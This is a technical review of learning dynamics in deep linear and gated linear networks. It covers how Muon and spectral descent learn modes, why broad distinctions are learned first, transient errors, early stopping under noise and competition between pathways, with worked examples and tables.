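Spectral descent has by this point learned that canaries fly better than it has learned that they grow.

In *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) studied Muon without momentum, starting from small random weights. The weights first align with the target, sooner if they start smaller, and then all the singular values grow at the same rate. Muon conserves p − q instead of p² − q², but only after alignment. Small starting weights still lead to nearly balanced final layers. Rhee and colleagues support these claims with calculations and simulations rather than full proofs.

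They also describe how, with steps of a fixed size, the weights jump back and forth across the solution when they get near it, unless the learning rate falls, for example by half at each step. The weights can also get trapped around the origin. If p starts at −α, q starts at α, and the step size is 2α, they alternate between two points forever. A smaller learning rate or many more hidden units makes this unlikely.

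In practice, Muon only approximates spectral descent. It makes the singular values of the update roughly equal with a few steps of an iterative method, Newton–Schulz, and adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) proves that these details change the final solution in linear classification with perfectly separable classes. Muon then ends at the boundary with the largest Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does, whereas exact spectral descent favours a different margin. The proof covers only linear models trained on the full data set. The solution probably changes because the constant matters once the gradient is very small. By the same reasoning, a linear network whose gradient started out far smaller than the constant would linger near the origin again.

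### What changes when features are learned together

Learning all modes at the same speed helps when the weak modes matter. Suppose the oak and the rose appear a hundred times less often in the four-item network's training data. The contrast between them keeps its final strength of 1, but its correlation with the outputs falls to 0.01. With a₀ = 0.001, gradient flow now brings the contrast to half that strength at time 345 instead of 3.45. Spectral descent on the full data set still finishes at time 1, because its updates don't depend on the size of the gradient.

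Several studies have found this advantage in larger problems. *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (2026) cites two of them. In one, spectral descent learned all the principal components of data with unequal class sizes at the same rate. In the other, Muon's updates were more balanced on data with many rare cases. The paper also cites a linear regression model with equally varied inputs, in which Muon with large batches behaved like a linear method. The advantage therefore seems to depend on uneven data or feature learning.

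Dragutinović and colleagues looked for cases where the strong features are worth learning. They trained a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, on handwritten digits with one added pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. They then tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits where the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

The network trained with SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape for much longer than the one trained with Muon, which began to use the pixel earlier and depended on it more at the end. But the result depended on the pixel's brightness, so neither optimizer is safer in general against misleading features. SGD reached the higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright enough to be the dominant feature, because SGD then learned the pixel first.

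A second experiment tested whether a linear network would find a structure shared by several tasks. The network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output. Each kind had its own layer, and all of them shared one 64 × 64 hidden weight matrix. Every input represented a number from 1 to 4, and the correct output depended only on that number. Training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output pairings.

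Both SGD and spectral descent fitted the 14 training pairings perfectly. The SGD network also gave correct outputs for the 35 unseen pairings, and its hidden matrix had a rank of about 4, the dimension of the task. The network trained with spectral descent failed on the unseen pairings and had a much higher effective rank. The problem resembles matrix completion, with the unseen pairings as the blank cells. The training pairings link all the input and output kinds into one connected group, and in earlier experiments small matrices tended to reach low rank under this condition. Spectral descent lost this tendency because it grows all the directions together.

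The same difference appeared in a small transformer, the type of network used in current language models. It had two layers, each with two attention heads, which pass information between positions in a sequence. The network was trained to continue sequences that moved around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. With SGD, it handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the step of 2, but with Muon it did poorly on the unseen step and its heads contributed more equally.

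Dragutinović and colleagues then tried to impose a learning order on the Muon network. Training the weights in stages helped, but presenting the data in stages didn't.

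## Temporary errors and the timing of generalization

Each time a network learns another mode, its answers change for every item and property that the mode involves. Some answers get worse before they get better, even though the total loss only falls. The order of learning also affects how well a network trained on noisy data predicts new cases, because the network usually learns strong signals before it fits the noise.

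### Why broad distinctions come first

In the four-item example, the distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the one between canary and salmon. Saxe and colleagues proved in their 2018 work on semantic development that broad distinctions are stronger than narrow ones in a class of hierarchical data. They generated the data with the branching model from their 2013 simulation. The model passes properties with values of plus or minus one down a tree.

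Suppose eight items sit at the tips of a tree with three levels of two-way branching, and each property has a 0.1 chance of changing sign on each branch. The similarity of two items is the product of their values, averaged over all properties. Each branch on the path between them multiplies this average by 0.8 (0.9 minus 0.1). Siblings are two branches apart, so their similarity is 0.64. Cousins are four branches apart, with a similarity of 0.41, and items on opposite sides of the root are six apart, with a similarity of 0.26.

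A mode's squared strength is proportional to an item's total similarity to the items on its own side of the distinction minus its total similarity to those on the other side.

| Distinction | Sum | Relative strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (all eight alike) | 1 + 0.64 + 2 × 0.41 + 4 × 0.26 = 3.51 | 1.87 |
| Four against four | 1 + 0.64 + 2 × 0.41 − 4 × 0.26 = 1.41 | 1.19 |
| Two against two | 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.82 | 0.91 |
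| One against one | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 | 0.60 |

The top split is stronger than the middle one by 4 × (0.41 − 0.26), and the middle is stronger than the bottom by 2 × (0.64 − 0.41). Broader splits are therefore stronger whenever items farther apart in the tree are less similar. In large regular trees, the learning time grows roughly as the square root of the number of groups at each level.

### Simulated networks and children

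In 2004, Rogers and McClelland reported this order in a multilayer nonlinear network trained on the properties of animals and plants. Its hidden activities first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Saxe and colleagues calculated the hidden activities of a linear network trained on tree-structured data and plotted them in the same way, with similar items close together. The two plots look much alike, which supports the explanation, but this comparison was made by eye between networks trained on different data and doesn't test the explanation's timing.

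Children, too, generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and developmental psychologists have described long periods of little change that end in abrupt reorganization. Children also generalize new facts more selectively as they get older. A young child who is told that a canary is warm-blooded may assume the same of distantly related things, while an older child may assume it only of close relatives.

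The linear network behaves similarly if it learns a new property of a familiar item by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. Its prediction for another item then depends on how similar the two items' hidden activities are. For a new fact about the canary, the formula of Saxe and colleagues gives these predictions in the four-item example:

| Modes learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak |
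| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All living things | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The above, and animals against plants | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| All four | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The tree model doesn't easily explain why people name things most readily at an intermediate level, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin", because it always favours the broadest level. Saxe and colleagues note that naming studies usually test older children and adults, whereas the broad-to-fine order comes from studies of infants who can't yet speak. Differences in word frequency could also contribute. However, people often learn intermediate categories first even in experiments that use artificial categories and control for frequency.

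Saxe and colleagues show that other patterns of similarity can make the intermediate distinctions strongest. In the eight-item tree, if cousins have a similarity of −0.3 and items on opposite sides of the root have a similarity of 0, the sum is 2.24 for two against two and 1.04 for four against four. By the difference formula above, this reversal requires cousins to be less alike than items from opposite sides. A bird would have to resemble a fish less than it resembles an oak, which seems odd for natural categories.

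The model matches child development only qualitatively, and it assumes that items don't look alike to the network at the start. Saxe and colleagues also list abilities that a linear network can't explain, including context-dependent reasoning and understanding other people's minds.

### How a salmon comes to fly

Children sometimes believe things that nobody has told them and that they can't have observed, for instance that worms have bones. The linear network makes errors of this kind as well. Its score for property m of item i is a sum over modes,

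∑ a uₘvᵢ,

where uₘ is the property's entry in the mode's output direction and vᵢ is the item's entry in its input direction. For "a salmon can fly", the four modes at full strength contribute

- all living things: √7 × (½/√7) × ½ = 0.25
- animals against plants: √3 × (½/√3) × ½ = 0.25
- canary against salmon: 1 × (1/√2) × (−1/√2) = −0.5
- oak against rose: 1 × 0 × 0 = 0.

The score starts near 0, rises to 0.25 with the first mode and to 0.5 with the second, and returns to 0 when the network learns to tell the canary from the salmon. Every mode only grows. The score falls because the third mode has a negative entry for the salmon. (In the diagonal network with a proxy feature, by contrast, a learned coefficient itself shrank.)

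Other answers go through similar detours:

| Statement | All living things | Animals against plants | Canary against salmon | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A canary can fly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A salmon can fly | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| An oak can fly | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| An oak can move | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent produces the error about the salmon because that error adds less to the loss than the improvement on the canary removes. As long as the network doesn't distinguish the two, it has to give both the same score for flying. A score of 0 for both would give a loss of ½, all from the canary, while a score of 0.5 for both gives a loss of only ¼. At the saddle with loss 1, the whole loss comes from eight errors of 0.5, for flying and swimming in the two animals and for bark and petals in the two plants.

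The false belief grows larger when the stages are better separated. With τ = 1 and a starting strength of a₀ = 0.001, the score for the flying salmon peaks at only 0.38, around time 2.6, because the third mode starts to grow before the second is complete. With a₀ = 0.000001, it reaches 0.48. Saxe and colleagues estimate that for two modes of similar strength, the duration of the error is proportional to the gap between their strengths and to the logarithm of 1/a₀.

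They also prove that a network with a single weight matrix never makes such detours if the inputs are white, because all its modes are learned on the same timescale. If the score for the flying salmon starts at 0, it stays there. Correlated inputs can cause an overshoot even in such a network, as they did for the proxy feature's coefficient.

### Noise as a crowd of weak modes

The four-item data contain no noise. In noisy data, some modes arise by chance in the training set, and a network that learns all of them will predict new cases badly. In *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning in deep linear networks*, Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) calculated how much of this error the order of learning prevents.

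In their model, a "teacher" network with a few modes generates the correct outputs, and a "student" network trains on these outputs plus random noise. θ is the true strength of a teacher mode, and s is still its strength in the noisy data. The training inputs are white, and there are as many examples as input dimensions. A is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, and is at most 1. The noise is scaled to be comparable in size to modes of strength around 1. The results are exact in the limit of many inputs and outputs.

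Pure noise has no structure, but its input-output correlation matrix still has singular values, which fill the range from 1 − √A to 1 + √A. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, noise adds about 50 modes with strengths between 0.29 and 1.71.

A real mode leaves a trace in the data only if its true strength exceeds a threshold,

θ > A^(1/4),

which is 0.84 for A = ½. Above the threshold, its strength in the data is

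s = √((1 + θ²)(A + θ²)) / θ.

This is always larger than θ, because the leading singular directions tilt towards whatever part of the noise happens to reinforce the signal. The overlap φ measures the tilt. It is the cosine of the angle between the true and observed input directions times the same cosine for the output directions, and the formula in the paper simplifies to

φ = (θ⁴ − A) / (θ³s).

Below the threshold, φ is zero. The data then contain no mode that points even partly in the right direction.

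### Test error over time

Lampinen and Ganguli start the student with its modes already aligned with those of the noisy data, so every learned strength a follows the familiar S-shaped curve towards s. The test error compares the student with the noise-free teacher on new inputs. If a learned mode has overlap φ with a true one, the squared distance between them is θ² − 2φθa + a². A noise mode corresponds to nothing in the teacher, so it adds a². Relative to a network that always outputs zero, the test error at time t is

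E(t) = [∑ (θ² − 2φθa + a²) + ∑ a²] / ∑ θ²,

where the first and last sums run over the teacher's modes and the middle one over the noise modes that the student can represent.

The time enters only through the learned strengths. For a single teacher mode of strength 3 in a network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 50 outputs, with τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the formula gives approximately these values:

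| Time | Test error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| End of training | 5.6 |

The signal has a strength of 3.25 in the data, so the student half-learns it at time 1.24. The strongest noise modes reach half their strength later, at 2.18. Between these times, the student's map is close to the teacher's. The student then learns the noise modes from strongest to weakest. Although the training error falls throughout, the student's predictions end up much worse than if it had always predicted zero.

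Early stopping, a common practice, ends training when the error on held-out data is lowest. For a single teacher mode, the terms for that mode are smallest at a = φθ, before the student has learned the mode completely. If the noise modes are still negligible, this gives a test error of 1 − φ² and a best stopping time of

t = (τ/2s) ln[(s/a₀ − 1) / (s/(φθ) − 1)],

or 1.51 in the example. Training the mode to full strength makes its error somewhat larger:

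| True strength θ | Strength in the data s | Overlap φ | Lowest error for the mode | Error if fully learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With several teacher modes, no single stopping time is best for all of them, because by the time the student learns a weaker mode, it has already taken the stronger ones past their best values. Lampinen and Ganguli describe an algorithm that avoids this problem by extracting the modes that stand out from the noise, reducing each to φθ, and setting the rest to zero. Its error is never higher than that of gradient descent with early stopping.

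In the test error formula, the number of hidden units affects only how many noise modes the student can learn. These modes are still small at the best stopping time, so a student with many more hidden units than the task needs can predict nearly as well as one of the right size.

The theory also explains why networks are slower to fit random labels than real ones. If we replace the outputs in the example with random numbers of the same overall variance, the signal's strength spreads over all the modes, and the strongest mode reaches only about 1.85. The network learns half of that strength by time 2.0, compared with 1.24 for the original signal.

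### Simulations and random starting weights

Lampinen and Ganguli compared the formula with simulations in which the networks had 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 50 outputs, and the teachers had one or three modes. Aligned students followed the predicted curves very closely. With three teacher modes, the error fell in several steps before it rose.

Students with random starting directions lagged slightly behind the aligned students, especially late in training, because they first had to align with the modes. The two groups' lowest test errors were nearly identical. Students with four weight matrices also reached the predicted lowest error, but they took much longer to align, so the formula predicts the best stopping time poorly for them.

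Martin and colleagues derived the strong-to-weak order for random starting directions, but they studied only how the network fits its training data. Claims about the test error of randomly started students therefore still rest on the simulations.

Nonlinear students with one or three hidden layers went through the same sequence of staged improvement, plateau and overfitting as linear ones, but they began to overfit earlier, particularly those with three hidden layers. Lampinen and Ganguli suggest that noise in a nonlinear network can attach to a strong mode the network has already learned, which can't happen in a linear network, where the modes are orthogonal.

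### Too few examples in some directions

White inputs make every input direction equally well measured. With a limited number of random examples, some directions vary little in the training set, so a little noise can cause a large error in the weights. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) analysed this case for networks with one output.

They begin with a single weight matrix that starts at zero. The true weights are random, with the same variance in every direction, and SNR is the ratio of this variance to that of the noise in the outputs. Let λ be the sum of the squared training inputs along a principal direction. The test error from that direction, relative to its starting value, is

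exp(−2λt/τ) + (1 − exp(−λt/τ))² / (λ · SNR).

The first term is the part of the rule that the network has yet to learn. The second is the noise it has fitted. The total test error is the average of this expression over all directions, plus a constant for the noise in the test outputs themselves. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping time for one direction,

t = (τ/λ) ln(1 + λ · SNR).

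With SNR = 5 and τ = 1:

| λ | Best stopping time | Error at that time | Error at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.79 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 4.05 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4.88 | 0.95 | 20 |

Directions with small λ are the slowest to learn and the most damaging if training continues. Their best stopping times never exceed τ · SNR, which is 5 here. A single stopping time somewhat below 5 therefore suits the weak directions and adds little error in the strong ones. Advani and Saxe found that early stopping came within 3 percent of the error of ridge regression with the best penalty on squared weights. When the weights and the noise are Gaussian, no method can achieve a lower error than this ridge regression.

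Overfitting is worst when there are as many examples as inputs, because λ can then be arbitrarily close to zero. With twice as many examples as inputs, the smallest λ is 0.17. With half as many, half of the directions have λ = 0, and the smallest λ among the others is 0.09. Adding inputs without adding examples can therefore reduce overfitting. Weights along the directions with λ = 0 never change from their starting values, so small starting weights matter for generalization.

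In 20 simulated runs with 300 inputs and 150, 300 or 600 examples, training and test errors closely matched the theory. The journal version by Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) adds that with accurate data, the best stopping time is longest when examples and inputs are about equal in number, because the slow directions are then worth learning.

For deeper networks with one output and small starting weights, Advani and Saxe reduce the effect of all layers after the first to a single number, which multiplies the learning speed of every direction. This number starts small, which causes a plateau, but the directions with large λ are still learned first. They conclude that early stopping should work about as well as it does with one weight matrix. Simulations agreed with the reduced equations.

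### When the early solution is worse

Early stopping works in these models because the real modes are stronger than the noise, or because the network learns the well-measured directions first. No stopping time recovers a real mode weaker than the threshold A^(1/4), because the data contain only noise where it should be. Just above the threshold, the student learns the mode at almost the same time as the strongest noise. In the earlier example, a mode with θ = 1 has a half-time of 2.15, compared with 2.18 for the noise, and fully learning the mode triples its error. For A = ½, fully learning a real mode improves predictions only if its true strength is above about 1.48.

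Saxe and colleagues derive the same threshold for categories. Suppose that K items share L properties, and that the rest of a table with N items and M properties is random. Their measure of category coherence is

C = SNR · KL/√(NM),

where SNR here compares how much more often the properties occur inside the category than outside with the random variation outside. A network doesn't learn the category at all if C is 1 or less. In the notation of Lampinen and Ganguli, C equals θ²/√A.

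With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has C = 1.26. Saxe and colleagues say that even a simple linear network can easily learn such a category. However, the learned directions match the true ones only weakly, since the overlap formulas give cosines below 0.5 for both.

Training on a related task can raise a mode above the detection threshold. Suppose two tasks have the same 100 inputs and 50 outputs each, and each task has a single mode of strength 0.8. Alone, each mode is below its threshold of 0.84. If both modes have the same input direction, the combined task has one mode of strength √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13, which is above the threshold of 1 for 100 outputs. Lampinen and Ganguli show that this benefit depends on the input directions that the tasks share, not on their output directions.

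A strong mode can also fail to generalize. Suppose the training data contain a real mode of strength 1 and a separate regularity of strength 2 that is absent from new cases. The network learns the regularity first, which raises the test error from 1 to 5, and learning the real mode then lowers it only to 4. The best time to stop is therefore before training begins. If the regularity instead has a strength of 0.5, the network learns the real mode first. When the stages are well separated, the test error falls to near zero, then rises to 0.25 as the network learns the regularity.

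The misleading part may even belong to a useful mode. For example, the four items might come from a shop where every animal is in a cage or tank and every plant is in a pot. Adding "confined" and "potted" to the properties raises the strength of the animal-plant mode from √3 to √5 and leaves the canary-salmon mode at 1. With a₀ = 0.001, the network's score for "a canary is confined" reaches 0.95 by time 2.2. The canary-salmon mode is then still below 10 percent of its final strength, so the network learns a property specific to the shop well before it learns which animal flies.

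The experiment on digits with an added pixel is an example of this, since SGD learned the pixel first when it was bright enough. Interference between tasks is a related effect. In calculations by Lampinen and Ganguli, the lowest test error reached on a task of moderate strength was higher when the network also learned a strong second task with a poorly aligned input direction. The second task had little effect on tasks that were already very strong on their own, but that effect was nearly always harmful unless the two input directions almost coincided.

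## Competition between pathways in gated linear networks

A deep linear network applies the same map to every input. A gated deep linear network contains several linear pathways, each switched on for a fixed set of inputs, and its output is the sum of the active pathways. Pathways that are active for the same inputs train on the same error, so if one learns a mode quickly, it removes the error from which the others would have learned that mode.

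Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, introduced these networks. In the simplest case the output is

ŷ = g₁M₁x + g₂M₂x + …,

where each M is a product of weight matrices and each gate g is 1 or 0, depending on the example. In the general definition, single layers and connections have gates, and pathways can share weight matrices.

The gates make the whole network nonlinear. Suppose the input is a pair of independent random numbers between −1 and 1, and the correct output is the first number in one context and the second in another. The best linear map averages the two numbers, which leaves half of the output's variance unexplained. A gated network with one pathway per context learns the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) and makes no errors.

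### The equations for a pathway

Under gradient flow, each pathway learns like an ordinary deep linear network with its own data set. The error that drives pathway k is

Σʸˣ(k) − ∑ⱼ MⱼΣˣˣ(j, k).

Here Σʸˣ(k) is the input-output correlation matrix for the examples on which pathway k is on, and Σˣˣ(j, k) is the input correlation matrix for the examples on which pathways j and k are both on. The gates affect the equations only through these matrices. Two pathways that are never on together and share no weights have no effect on each other.

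To split these equations into modes, Saxe and colleagues assume that the correlation matrices have matching singular directions and that the starting weights line up with them. For balanced pathways with two weight matrices each, a mode then obeys

τ daₖ/dt = 2aₖ(sₖ − ∑ⱼ λⱼₖaⱼ).

Here aₖ is the mode's learned strength in pathway k, sₖ is its strength in that pathway's data, and λⱼₖ is the sum of the squared inputs along the mode over the examples that pathways j and k share. With one pathway, this is the logistic equation. With several, it is the Lotka–Volterra equation that Berthier found for diagonal networks, with the pathways as competing species.

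### Two pathways for the same mode

Suppose a network has to do the same task in two contexts, and the task has a single mode with a strength of 1 in each. One pathway is on in both contexts, and each context also has a specialised pathway of its own. Two pathways are therefore on at any time, the shared one with learned strength a and a specialised one with learned strength b. If they all start at the same small strength ε, the two specialised pathways stay equal, and with τ = 1

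da/dt = 4a(1 − a − b)

db/dt = 2b(1 − a − b).

The shared pathway grows twice as fast because it learns from examples from both contexts. The logarithm of a always rises by twice as much as the logarithm of b, so b = √(εa), and learning stops when a + b = 1.

For ε = 0.001, the specialised pathways have reached only 0.022 by the time the shared one reaches 0.5. The final strengths are 0.969 for the shared pathway and 0.031 for each specialised one. Any other split that adds up to 1 would fit the data equally well, so the outcome depends entirely on the course of training.

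If the faster pathway grows r times as fast as the slower one, the same argument gives

b = ε^(1 − 1/r) a^(1/r).

The slower pathway then ends with these strengths:

| Ratio of growth rates r | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.000001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.031 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.0056 | 0.00003 |

The exponent has the same form as the one that describes how far the strongest mode gets ahead in early training. The weaker mode eventually catches up in that case, but the slower pathway stops learning permanently because the faster one has eliminated the error they share.

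The split affects the network's output in a third context where only the shared pathway is on. The output there has 97 percent of the correct strength if training started from ε = 0.001, but only 73 percent if it started from ε = 0.1.

### Depth and small head starts

When two pathways grow at the same rate, any difference between them has to come from their starting weights. Pathways with two weight matrices keep the ratio at which they started. With N matrices in each pathway, the equations are

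da/dt = N a^(2 − 2/N)(1 − a − b)

db/dt = N b^(2 − 2/N)(1 − a − b),

and for N of 3 or more the difference

b^(−(1 − 2/N)) − a^(−(1 − 2/N))

stays constant. When both strengths are tiny, a small head start makes this difference large, and it is still just as large at the end of training. These are the final strengths if one pathway starts at 0.0011 and the other at 0.001:

| N | Pathway with the head start | Other pathway |
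| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 13 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, discovered this effect of depth in networks whose pathways are always on rather than gated. In the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, random starting weights give every pathway the same start, so the pathways share each mode equally. At any finite width, the pathways start with chance differences, which depth amplifies.

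The simulated networks had two pathways, 1,000 units per hidden layer and starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. The data were an eight-item version of the four-item table, with fifteen properties. With two weight matrices per pathway, the pathways divided the modes roughly evenly. The split was already uneven with three and four matrices, and with seven, each of the strongest modes was largely in one pathway. That pathway varied with the random starting weights. Networks with tanh units or ReLUs (rectified linear units, which set negative values to zero) showed the same trend.

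The theory doesn't predict that different pathways will learn different modes. Shi and colleagues say so, although they also describe the result as pathways with specialised representations. One pathway could learn several modes, or all of them.

Impairing a pathway early in training has much the same effect as starting it with smaller weights. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that after an early deficit in one pathway, the other learns more of the feature, and that this effect grows as depth increases from 2 to 13.

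Gradient flow never reverses a one-sided split, but gradient descent with large steps can, as Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*. Once the network fits a mode, the curvature of the loss for that mode is N times the sum of a^(2 − 2/N) over the pathways, where N is the number of matrices in each pathway and a is the strength of the mode in that pathway. For two pathways with 20 matrices each and a mode of strength 1, the curvature is 20 if one pathway has the whole mode and 10.7 if they share it equally.

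Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature. This limit is 0.1 for the one-sided split and 0.19 for the equal one. At a learning rate between these limits, one pathway first takes over the mode, as under gradient flow. The error then starts to oscillate, and the oscillations move strength to the other pathway until the curvature is low enough for gradient descent to settle. Kim and Lee also saw this in tanh networks with three weight matrices per pathway. With two matrices, the curvature is the same for every split, so large steps do not have this effect.

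Pathways of different depths also grow at different rates. If both start at 0.001, a pathway with two matrices ends at 0.996 and one with three matrices ends at 0.004. Large steps also reduce this imbalance, but they don't make the split equal. For pathways with three and seven matrices and a mode of strength 1, the curvature is lowest when the shallower pathway has about 81 percent of the mode.

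### Why shared pathways learn faster

Saxe and colleagues studied the advantage of shared pathways in a routing task. Each input arrives through one of seven input domains and must produce an output in one of seven output domains. All 49 routes have the same task, mapping four items to seven properties as in the four-item example. Each input domain has its own first weight matrix and each output domain has its own last weight matrix, but all routes share the same hidden matrix. The gates switch on only the two domains in use.

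Training covers four output domains for each input domain, or 28 routes in all. Each outer matrix learns from four of these routes and the hidden matrix from all 28, so the hidden matrix learns faster. If p is a mode's strength in each outer matrix and q its strength in the hidden one, then

τ dp/dt = (1/7) pq(s − λp²q)

τ dq/dt = p²(s − λp²q).

The quantity 7p² − q² stays constant, so if p and q start small, q ends up about √7 times as large as p. Simulations confirmed this ratio.

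These equations assume that all domains use the same directions in the hidden layer. The gates allow this but don't require it, since each route could instead have its own group of hidden units. Saxe and colleagues compared networks with ten domains on each side in which 1, 4 or all 100 routes passed through each hidden matrix, and found that more sharing led to faster learning. When all layers start with equally small weights, their equations imply that the network with four routes per matrix leaves its first plateau about 2.5 times sooner than the network with one route per matrix, and the fully shared network about 24 times sooner.

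They conclude that shared pathways will win when one network contains both kinds. The comparison doesn't prove this because it was between separate networks. The two-pathway example supports the conclusion but also shows that the margin depends on the starting weights.

The theory predicts that a network that could memorise each route separately will instead learn a common code for all of them, and will therefore handle routes it has never trained on. In the simulation with seven domains, each item produced the same hidden activity whichever domain it came from, and the outputs on the 21 untrained routes were correct.

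With ten domains, this worked reliably only when training covered about 40 percent of the output domains for each input domain. When training covered fewer, the shared solution's speed advantage was too small, and the error on untrained routes was large.

Saxe and colleagues repeated the test with images. They made 10,000 tasks from MNIST by combining 100 ways of scrambling the pixels with 100 ways of reassigning the labels, and 1,600 tasks from CIFAR-10 by combining 40 rotations with 40 reassignments. For CIFAR-10, a pretrained network first converted the images into features. Accuracy on untrained routes again became nearly perfect at about 40 percent coverage. In a nonlinear version for MNIST, about 25 percent was enough. In the similar experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, SGD generalised from 14 of 49 pairings, or about 29 percent, so the threshold isn't the same in every setting.

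Small starting weights were essential for generalizing to untrained routes. Networks with large starting weights fitted the trained routes equally well but failed on the untrained ones, because each input domain kept its own random representation.

### Matching a ReLU network to its pathways

A ReLU multiplies its input by 1 when that input is positive and by 0 when it is negative, so it is a linear unit with a gate. Any ReLU network therefore has an exact gated linear counterpart, with gates copied from its units. The counterpart explains little if every unit has its own gating pattern. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) looks for a counterpart that has as few gating patterns as possible but still produces the same outputs as the ReLU network throughout training.

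The first task has four examples with three input numbers each. The first two numbers are 1 or −1, and the correct output is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. This is the exclusive-or problem (XOR), which no linear rule can solve from those two numbers alone. The third number is Δ times the correct output, so a linear rule can separate the two classes whenever Δ is above zero.

One candidate network has two pathways, one for the positive examples and one for the negative ones, and each learns a mode of strength Δ/2. Another has four pathways, one for each example, and each learns a mode of strength √(1/8 + Δ²/16). At Δ = 1 the strengths are 0.50 and 0.43, so the two-pathway network is faster. At Δ = 0.5 they are 0.25 and 0.38, so the four-pathway network is faster. The strengths are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82.

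In simulations, a ReLU network with 128 hidden units followed the loss curve of whichever candidate was faster. Below the crossover, it learned a nonlinear rule even though a linear one would have worked.

The second task is closer to the four-item example. The input specifies one of eight items and one of three contexts. Some of the item's properties are the same in every context, and others apply in only one. The ReLU network's gated linear counterpart has one pathway that is always on and three that are each on in two of the three contexts. This differs from the natural modular solution, which would have one pathway for each context.

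Pathways that are each active in two contexts can together produce an output in only one. To add 1 to an output in context 1 only, the pathway for contexts 1 and 2 and the pathway for contexts 1 and 3 each add ½, and the pathway for contexts 2 and 3 subtracts ½. The total is 1 in context 1 and 0 in the other two. These shared pathways learn faster than one pathway per context because each trains on twice as many examples. When Jarvis and colleagues trained all six pathways together, the three single-context ones remained inactive, which is more direct evidence for the race between pathways than a comparison of separate networks.

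The predicted loss curve closely matched the curves of the ReLU network and the simulated gated network, and the two networks' outputs agreed at the times sampled. The fit was as good with four and five contexts, where each specialised pathway is on in all contexts but one. Jarvis and colleagues show the agreement in graphs but don't give an error measure.

With a second hidden layer, the match was less close. Across 100 runs, the loss dropped at different times because the weights took varying amounts of time to align with the data. The timing varied similarly in the gated network, and the most typical runs of the two networks agreed closely, but the theory can't predict the timing of a single run.

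Jarvis and colleagues also argue that no other set of gates would fit the network with one hidden layer. In their proof, they claim that a useful hidden unit must respond either to the context alone or to a single example. But with two items and two contexts, a unit with item weights of 1 and −0.5 and context weights of 1 and −0.6 does neither, because it is on for three of the four combinations. The case for these particular pathways therefore depends more on the simulations than on the proof.

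### Where the gates come from

In all of these calculations, the researchers supply the gates. Saxe and colleagues treat them as part of the data set and leave inferring good ones to future work. In a ReLU network, the same weights determine a unit's gate and its output, so training can change the gate and, with it, the pathway's data set. Constant gates were enough for the one-hidden-layer tasks of Jarvis and colleagues, which is a large part of why the theory fits so well.

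One proposed way to find the gates is to record which examples activate each hidden unit at several points in training, over several runs, and then group units with similar patterns. For the task with three contexts, four groups reproduced the four pathways exactly, while fewer groups mixed the pathways together. The method needs a trained ReLU network, so it can only explain results after training.

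For a new task, someone therefore has to propose candidate pathways before using the theory to rank them by speed. This ranking is very informative for the XOR task, where the candidates are few and obvious. Jarvis and colleagues note that if a network needs many different gating patterns, its pathways become as hard to interpret as its individual units.

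## Staged learning in nonlinear networks

A gated network with fixed gates is a sum of linear networks. Ordinary nonlinear networks have no fixed gates, but many also learn in stages when their weights start small. Zhang and colleagues offer one explanation for several architectures, in which a wide network behaves for a while like a network with one hidden unit, then like one with two, and so on.

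A layer can be written as a sum over units. Each unit computes a function of the layer's input using its incoming weights, then multiplies the result by its outgoing weights. The units are hidden neurons in a fully connected layer, kernels (small filters that slide across an image) in a convolutional layer, and attention heads in an attention layer. Here, a map counts as simple if a few units can produce it. Simple maps have low rank in linear networks and few kinks in ReLU networks.

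### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Suppose a network sits at a critical point. With suitable outgoing weights, a new unit of any of these kinds leaves both the map and the zero gradients unchanged:

- In any network, the new unit can copy an existing unit's incoming weights, and the two then share the outgoing weights.
- If a unit with zero incoming weights always outputs zero, all the new unit's weights can be zero.
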